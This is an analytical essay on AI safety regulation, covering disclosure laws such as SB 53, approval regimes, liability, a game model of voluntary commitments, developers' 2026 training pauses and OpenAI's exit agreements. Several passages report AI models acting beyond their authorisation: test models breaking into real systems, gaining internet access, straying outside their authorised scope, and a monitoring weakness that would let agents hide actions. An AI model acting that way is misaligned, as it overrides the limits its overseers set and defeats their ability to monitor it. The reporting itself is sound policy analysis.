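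By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). It cited the pace of progress, noting that its Claude Mythos Preview model had that year found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. The Advanced AI Framework published alongside this statement (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the disclosure duties and adds a public risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish a review that includes whether the redactions were appropriate. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, which addresses the weakness of a fixed $1 million cap, though Anthropic does not propose a percentage.

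Anthropic has a clear interest in the rules it proposes. It acknowledged in 2025 that the framework it wanted to make mandatory resembled its own Responsible Scaling Policy and the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The law would therefore have required little new from Anthropic or these rivals, and more from any large developer without such a policy. Anthropic also disclosed that it has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing at the start of June, days before it published the new proposal. A company that markets itself as careful may gain from rules that reward care. But revenue-based fines and a power to block releases would apply to Anthropic's own models too. The case for disclosure also doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, since Ball and Kokotajlo,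 who were on opposite sides of the SB 1047 dispute, had argued for much of it in 2024.

Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a model. It suggests governments could begin with lighter measures, and it leaves open whether an agency should be able to stop a release on its own or have to ask a court.

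## The case that disclosure is not enough

Some critics of SB 53 and similar laws think a government must be able to block a dangerous model, a power Anthropic remains undecided about. They object that a disclosure law lets a company choose its own safety standard. They also point out that someone who learns of a danger from a system card may be unable to stop it.

The importance of that second objection depends on who bears the risk. A nutrition label works tolerably well because the person reading it is usually the one who will eat the food, and can buy something else. The victims of an engineered pathogen may never have used the model that helped to make it, so reading the model's system card would not have protected them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, treats this as a market failure, because the risks fall on whole populations while developers and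 users collect most of the rewards. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that relying on commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His claim is broadly true of drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors, but much less so of ordinary software.

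### A developer that breaks no rule

Suppose the company in the invented case had written a weaker safety framework, in which it promised extra safeguards only for a model that can guide someone with no scientific training through every step of making a pathogen. The company's testers find that the new model can guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through most of the steps, which is below the threshold. The company reports the result accurately, explains why its framework requires no extra safeguards, and releases the model on schedule. Seven months later, a former laboratory technician uses the model to make a pathogen that kills sixty people.

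That counts as a catastrophe under SB 53, whose threshold is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. Yet the company seems to have met all its main duties under the law.

| Duty under SB 53 | What the company did | What would have been a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework covering ten topics | Published one with a very high threshold for extra safeguards | Leaving out a topic |
| Follow the framework | Compared the result with the threshold and acted accordingly | Ignoring a result above the threshold |
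| Publish a summary of risk assessments with the model | Included the pathogen result | Leaving the assessment out |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about risk | Described the result accurately | Reducing it to a line about biology questions |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Sent them | Withholding them |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Reported the deaths within three days of learning of them | Reporting late |
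| Refrain from retaliation | Left the testers in their jobs | Dismissing a tester for a protected report |

The deaths trigger only one of these duties, the incident report, which comes too late to save the victims. A worried tester could have gone to the attorney general earlier, and the company could not lawfully have punished the report if the tester was among the safety staff whom SB 53 protects for reporting a catastrophic risk. But the attorney general would have had no breach to sue over.

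The weak threshold was public for seven months. Researchers could have compared it with those of other developers, and customers or journalists could have pressed the company to lower it. They might have succeeded, but the company was free to ignore them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Under that law, the company would have had to defend the threshold itself, and a court could have found it unreasonable.

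American drug law once had a similar gap. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was toxic. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and *Certified Safe* puts the death toll at over 100. The law at the time punished false labels but did not require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a case against Massengill only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it did not. If the label had read "solution", the company would have broken no federal law. The following year, Congress required evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold.

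### What the coalition asked of the Senate

On 16 September 2026, while senators were negotiating a federal AI bill, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. ARI (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. The unusually broad group of signatories includes organisations concerned with extreme AI risks, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed transparency measures with Dean Ball two years earlier, also signed.

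The signatories' main demand is that the government, "not AI companies", set binding and enforceable safety standards, which they call a "minimum requirement" for any law. Their minimum for a federal framework also includes mandatory, independent audits, because companies can limit the scope of voluntary checks, and permission for states to add their own rules. They mention whistleblower protection near the end of the letter, alongside safety rules for children's use of chatbots, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

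That ranking is slightly odd, since the signatories cite "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for the Senate to act. They don't explain the ranking, but the case of the weak framework suggests a possible reason. A protected report is most useful to an official who has a rule to enforce. The signatories say little about what the rules should contain or who in government should write them. Their letter is good evidence that dissatisfaction with disclosure reaches well beyond AI safety groups, but much weaker evidence that government standards would work.

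### The stronger tools

A binding standard requires the same conduct of every covered company, whatever its framework promises. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Inspectors could test this capability without agreeing on how dangerous the model is. But the shutdown order would have come after the sixty deaths, and a company can't shut down a stolen copy of its model running elsewhere. Preventing the deaths would have required a different standard that set the test result at which a developer must add safeguards.

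**Approval before release.** Under approval regulation a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new types of aircraft:

1. A developer planning a model above a large computing threshold applies for permission to train it. The application describes the model, estimates how its abilities will develop, and verifies that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
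2. While the regulator monitors training, it lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the regulator checks the results of those experiments against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The company with the weak framework could not have chosen its own threshold under this system. It would also have had to show that the model was safe enough, whereas under SB 53 it could release the model without persuading anyone. Approval before training is also meant to ensure that security is adequate before there is a finished model to steal.

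*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's safety record as grounds for optimism. American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. An approval system therefore depends on applicants disclosing information honestly. The paper recommends stronger whistleblower protection as part of its scheme, and names unauthorised use of a model inside the company as one of the main ways a developer might evade the rules.

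**Liability.** Legislators can also make developers pay for harm without specifying in advance how to prevent it. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents (systems that act on their own) and hold the agents' operators and developers liable. Crowell & Moring describe a House bill, the CLAIM Act, with the same aim. Neither bill would clearly help the families in the pathogen case, who would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

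Even a broad liability law can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose releasing a model two months early brings in $200 million but adds a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so the company ought to wait. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its expected liability is at most $100 million, so releasing early is still profitable. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between liability and harm, if any insurer would offer enough cover.

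In September 2026 Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban systems that surpass human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development generally until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's threshold as 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above that threshold, or deploy an unreleased one.

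After that, developers would need the department's approval before deployment. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill also bans certain "precursor" abilities, including help with designing biological weapons, so the model in the pathogen case might have been illegal whatever safeguards the company added.

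The definition of superintelligence has already narrowed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The later press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, included only systems that exceed human performance across "most domains". Current models already match people at many tasks, so a court might have read the earlier wording to cover products on sale.

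Several employees of AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But the Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the letter to the Senate a week earlier, told Roll Call that it preferred "a more measured approach". A group can want binding standards without wanting a ban. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), objected that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances, as well as lower costs for families. His objection seems stronger against the pause, which would stop work on models far short of superintelligence.

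### Replies from defenders of disclosure

One reply is that regulators have no agreed tests to enforce. *Certified Safe* concedes much of this. Two of the five main challenges it identifies are writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them. It urges work on both before an approval system begins. An agency without good tests might refuse every model, or approve models based on the developer's own arguments, which would be little better than disclosure.

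Supporters of stronger rules can answer that the developer lacks reliable tests too. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, a disclosure law still lets the company release it, while an approval law makes the company wait. Agencies can also start with limited powers and gain more later. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress added a requirement for effectiveness trials in 1962. These arguments work well for standards that inspectors can already check, such as a shutdown capability or protection against theft. Requiring approval of a whole model has a real drawback, because weak tests would also keep safe and useful models off the market.

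Defenders of disclosure also warn that strict rules may entrench large firms, which can spread the cost over more revenue and afford more lawyers. The usual answer is to regulate only very expensive models, which would spare small software companies that don't train them. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models above $100 million in 2024 and projected a $1 billion training run by 2027. If certification cost $20 million (an invented figure), it would add 20% to the cost of a $100 million model and 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model.

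That protects small companies better than it protects challengers to the leaders. A new developer has to clear the same process as OpenAI with less money and no product earning revenue. The Sanders and Casar pause could make this worse. It stops the deployment of unreleased systems but, according to The Standard, does not ban the sale of those already released. A company with a model on the market could keep its customers while a rival's finished model waited for the new department to hire its staff. The risk of entrenching the leaders is therefore a good reason to set deadlines for approval decisions and subsidise testing for new entrants, but a weaker reason to let the largest developers set their own thresholds.

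The reply most consistent with the disclosure view is that disclosure gives legislators the evidence to write good standards later. Bommasani and colleagues made a version of this argument to California. But when companies choose their own tests, the results are hard to compare, and a company has little reason to run a test that might embarrass it. An approval process also produces evidence, from experiments the regulator has agreed to beforehand. The signatories of the Senate letter think the summer's incidents with AI agents already provide enough evidence for binding rules.

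Disclosure could still come first if the same law set a date for a stronger requirement, as SB 53 did for independent audits before legislators amended it.

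## Do voluntary commitments hold under competition?

Whether developers need stronger legal requirements depends partly on how well they keep promises that no law enforces. Those promises are harder to keep when they require a safeguard that takes time or money and a rival goes without it.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to keep a costly safeguard, such as two months of extra testing before every release. Each can keep it or quietly drop it. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units, with A's first.

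| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it, because it reaches the market first. If B drops the safeguard, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore gains 1 by dropping it whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither company is reckless and each sincerely wants both to keep the safeguard.

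Now suppose a developer that drops the safeguard pays a penalty of 2 if someone finds out, which happens with probability p. Dropping it is worth 4 − 2p if the rival keeps its promise, and 2 − 2p if the rival does not. Keeping the safeguard pays more when 4 − 2p < 3 in the one case and when 2 − 2p < 1 in the other. Both conditions come to p > 1/2, so a company that expects a better than even chance of discovery should keep its promise whatever its rival does. (This is the same deterrence calculation as for the invented company with the pathogen result.)

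Companies release models repeatedly, so they can also punish each other. Suppose each keeps the safeguard until it sees the other drop it, and then drops it for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a company places on the next release relative to the current one. Keeping the safeguard forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Dropping it is worth 4 now and 2 at every later release, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Even without an outside penalty, keeping it is worth at least as much if δ is 1/2 or more. But if the rival takes two releases to notice, δ has to be at least 0.71. Secrecy therefore makes a promise harder to sustain. So does a belief that the next model or two will decide the contest, because companies then place little value on later releases.

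In the game, a company gains by dropping a safeguard alone, which isn't always true in practice. If distrustful customers cut the payoff for doing so from 4 to 2.5, each developer would do best to keep the safeguard as long as its rival did, and a mere promise could help by reassuring the rival. Voluntary commitments probably hold for some safeguards and fail for others, depending on what the safeguards cost and who can see whether they are in place.

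### What companies could show for their 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

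The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one passage, but its listed company scores fit the lower figure.) Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

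A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights very well and say nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. High scores can mislead too. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically met the watermarking indicators for those models, and Meta got credit for its child-protection partnerships even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

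The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the text better. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their word, but much better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether they had, which means a low p in the game.

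Two scorecards from December 2025 suggest this had not improved much. The average developer score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 figures the California Report cites, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Its researchers revised the indicators in between, which may explain part of the fall. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight developers and gave none of them more than a C+. The institute campaigns for strict regulation and signed the coalition letter to the Senate, so its grades deserve some caution. Both scorecards predate SB 53's duties, which began in January 2026.

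### Promises that companies changed

Changes to published promises are easier to establish because the companies' own documents record them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

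Some later changes were narrow. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic dropped the requirement that its next security standard stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It wrote in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the relevant threats did not warrant the extra protection. That may be right, but Anthropic began applying the standard that same month, so it relaxed the standard just as it became binding.

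The third version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
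- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control. Anthropic would then delay until its own protection was at least as good.

Neither promise covers a careless rival close behind, which is the case where the game predicts trouble. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the situation each promise covers has arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The policy describes a "collective action problem" in which a careful developer stops, careless ones continue and set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe. According to Firstpost, the company also cited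 "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic's argument is about the good of society, whereas the payoffs in the game are private, but both lead a company to drop the safeguard, and an outsider can't tell which was the reason. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before it had forced a costly pause. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was giving up on hard commitments, but he thought it better to say so openly than to break them silently later. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February.

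The policy did have some effect while the pledge stood. Anthropic says that to comply, it built stronger filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The company withdrew the pledge before compliance became expensive.

OpenAI made its own standard partly dependent on competitors in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows it to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI says such a release raises the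 risk to everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

The conditions make the clause less permissive than the critics' summary suggests, because a company that must keep stronger safeguards than its worst rival can't lower its own to the same level. But the least careful developer with a dangerous model would still set the level that OpenAI has to beat, and OpenAI would need to know a good deal about that developer's safeguards to apply the test honestly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, leaves the final decision on safeguards to the company's leadership.

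### Late and missing system cards

In the same post OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". It had launched GPT-4.1 the day before without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That description was defensible, since OpenAI already had stronger models, but OpenAI was deciding which releases the promise covered. Earlier that year it had launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing the tool's system card.

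Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a first, short model card on 16 April. It had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would come when the model was generally available, though anyone could already try it. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google maintained that it was honouring them.

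xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside could read the results in the meantime. xAI had also promised to finish its safety framework by May and published it in August.

All three delays are small compared with abandoning a pledge to pause, and most of the documents did appear. But a system card takes a company far less work than two months of extra testing, and anyone can see whether it has been published. If companies miss such an easy, visible promise, there is less reason to trust them to keep harder ones that nobody can check. SB 53 now makes publishing on time a legal duty.

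### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that voluntary commitments can hold under competition comes from decisions in 2026 that slowed companies down. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

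It paused again in September, and Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own.

| Step | Reason the company gave | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: no public release of its Mythos model | Cybersecurity concerns | That the public could not use the model |
| OpenAI, August: two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | The hack of Hugging Face, and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | OpenAI's own account |
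| Anthropic, summer: pause in some higher-risk training and in outside cybersecurity tests | Unauthorised access to real computer systems by Claude models under test | Anthropic's own account, published on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September: pause in training its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | OpenAI's own account, and a software flaw that its agents found while testing the new defences |
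| OpenAI, September: no October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | That the model did not come out |

No statute required any of these steps. SB 53 does require a large developer to follow its published framework, which could have put some legal pressure on OpenAI. But OpenAI addresses its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its separate Preparedness Framework also covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A court might treat the voluntary document as enforceable too, but keeping the documents separate lets each company argue that its more ambitious promises remain voluntary.

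The Preparedness Framework probably influenced the August pause. It requires extra safeguards during development for any model at the level OpenAI calls Critical. Forlini describes this as a commitment to pause development, but the published wording is weaker, requiring adequate safeguards and "extreme caution". OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, after warning that Astra might be at that level, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at Critical, and still judged it by the existing framework.

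OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the hack had made them more urgent. They include closer monitoring of models in training, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. Neither figure measures how the two-week delay affected OpenAI's position against its rivals. The company began releasing Astra in early September.

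Most of the pauses followed incidents in which the company's own models broke into other people's systems. A developer has selfish reasons to prevent such break-ins, since it faces lawsuits and angry customers, and a model that escapes its test environment may damage the developer's own network. After such an incident, dropping the safeguard may no longer be in its interest, even if a rival drops its own. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do if an internal test suggested a danger to strangers, as in the pathogen case.

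The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributed both the September pause and the decision to hold the model back to the company's safety standards. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, with several AI bills before Congress, and a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. Both probably contributed to the decision. Still, OpenAI accepted a delay that no regulator had demanded while it was racing other developers, and the simple version of the game predicts that it would not.

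In every case, outsiders could verify only a limited amount. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to its work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that these had included pausing higher-risk training for several weeks. The statements may be compatible, because a company can pause some work without slowing down overall. But a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint would not have known about it. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic also did not say when its pause on outside cybersecurity tests would end.

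METR and the non-profit Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

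In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors on 16 November, six weeks after training had resumed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access, which OpenAI sets according to each evaluation's needs, falls short of Altman's pledge.

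OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in August for tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across companies and countries. His proposal would make sense if he thought one company's restraint would not last unless others shared it.

### Lessons from the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers better data on whether voluntary programmes change conduct. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical makers responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. Members had to adopt the codes, but for more than a decade they assessed their own progress, without outside certification.

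Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the pollution figures that American plants must report to the federal government, adjusted for toxicity. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

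Members may differ from other companies in ways that affect pollution, so a simple comparison could mislead. In a 2013 study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by using factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have affected its pollution directly. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year over the same period.

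The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In a companion study of 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2005, membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. The effect is very large and depends on the same kind of statistical correction, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

The difference plausibly depends on who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours and attract little attention. The AI pauses fit this pattern. A model that hacks another company resembles an explosion, whereas a weak threshold for biological risk resembles emissions, because the harm would fall on strangers and the company might never be held responsible. If the comparison holds, voluntary norms are more reliable for security and the control of models than for dangers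 that reach the public through users.

Other research suggests that voluntary commitments hold better when backed by inspection and the threat of expulsion. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had poor compliance records. Plants also kept their promises better when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, which favours voluntary norms.

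In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes. They found signs that the forestry programme, which had expelled members for non-compliance, attracted cleaner companies, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. AI companies have no equivalent of INPO's inspections of nuclear plants. They also have no equivalent of the reporting law that let King and Lenox measure chemical makers' broken promises, which already required every large plant to report its emissions.

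### What would settle the question

The evidence so far fits the view that companies keep promises that burden them little or protect them, and revise promises that would put them behind a rival. But it comes from a handful of companies over about three years. It would help to have a record of every dated safety promise that estimates how much each one burdened the company and includes an outside judgement of whether the company kept it, changed it in advance or broke it. If the more burdensome promises survived about as often as the others, the game would be a poor guide to how AI developers behave.

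SB 53 makes part of this record easier to compile, because large developers must publish and explain changes to their frameworks. Researchers could compare promises in these legally binding frameworks with similar ones in voluntary documents. If companies weakened both at the same rate, legal force would add little. Researchers would also have to check whether the binding promises were vaguer from the start.

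The most informative case would be one in which a developer found a danger to the public in its own tests, with no embarrassing incident beforehand, while a rival was about to release a comparable model without the relevant safeguard. Assessors with access to the test logs and the release decision would report whether the developer waited. No such case has clearly happened yet. One developer waiting would not prove that voluntary norms work, but several doing so at different companies would be strong evidence that they do, and several failing to wait would be strong evidence that they don't. The White House accord's deadlines this winter are much easier to meet, since hiring an auditor and forming a board committee need not delay any release.

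## How confidentiality agreements silence employees, and what the exceptions allow

Many employees of AI developers have signed contracts that limit what they can say if their employer breaks a safety promise. Leaked documents show in unusual detail how OpenAI used such contracts with departing staff until 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, according to the passage Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Equity often made up most of an OpenAI employee's pay and could be worth millions of dollars.

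Five days later Vox published leaked documents that showed how the company got people to sign:

1. The equity terms required departing staff to sign a "general release" within 60 days. That usually means only a promise not to sue over past disputes.
2. The release that OpenAI actually sent them was much longer, and included the bans on disclosure and criticism. In two cases the offer expired after seven days.
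3. When employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, the company warned them that not signing could affect their equity.
4. One former employee took legal advice and still refused. OpenAI then told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales in which holders of a private company's equity can turn it into cash.

Most people signed the agreement, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, did not. He risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Exclusion from tender offers would have left him with equity he couldn't sell.

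OpenAI reversed course within a week. Sam Altman wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released them from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual provision also stops the company from criticising the employee.

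Altman's account is disputed. His signature is on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity, although he may have signed them without reading every clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, so it lasted about five years. No court or regulator intervened in that time. The provision ended because Kokotajlo refused to sign and other people leaked documents.

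### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits.
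- It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let them raise such concerns publicly too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI's reversal had already met much of the first request. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would judge whether the other processes had failed. The signatories conceded that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

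That same month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment markets. In a follow-up letter of 1 July, their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, alleged four violations, which his firm summarises in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

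- The ban on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- They had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for people whose reports lead to penalties.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The Washington Post, which obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, could not find out whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

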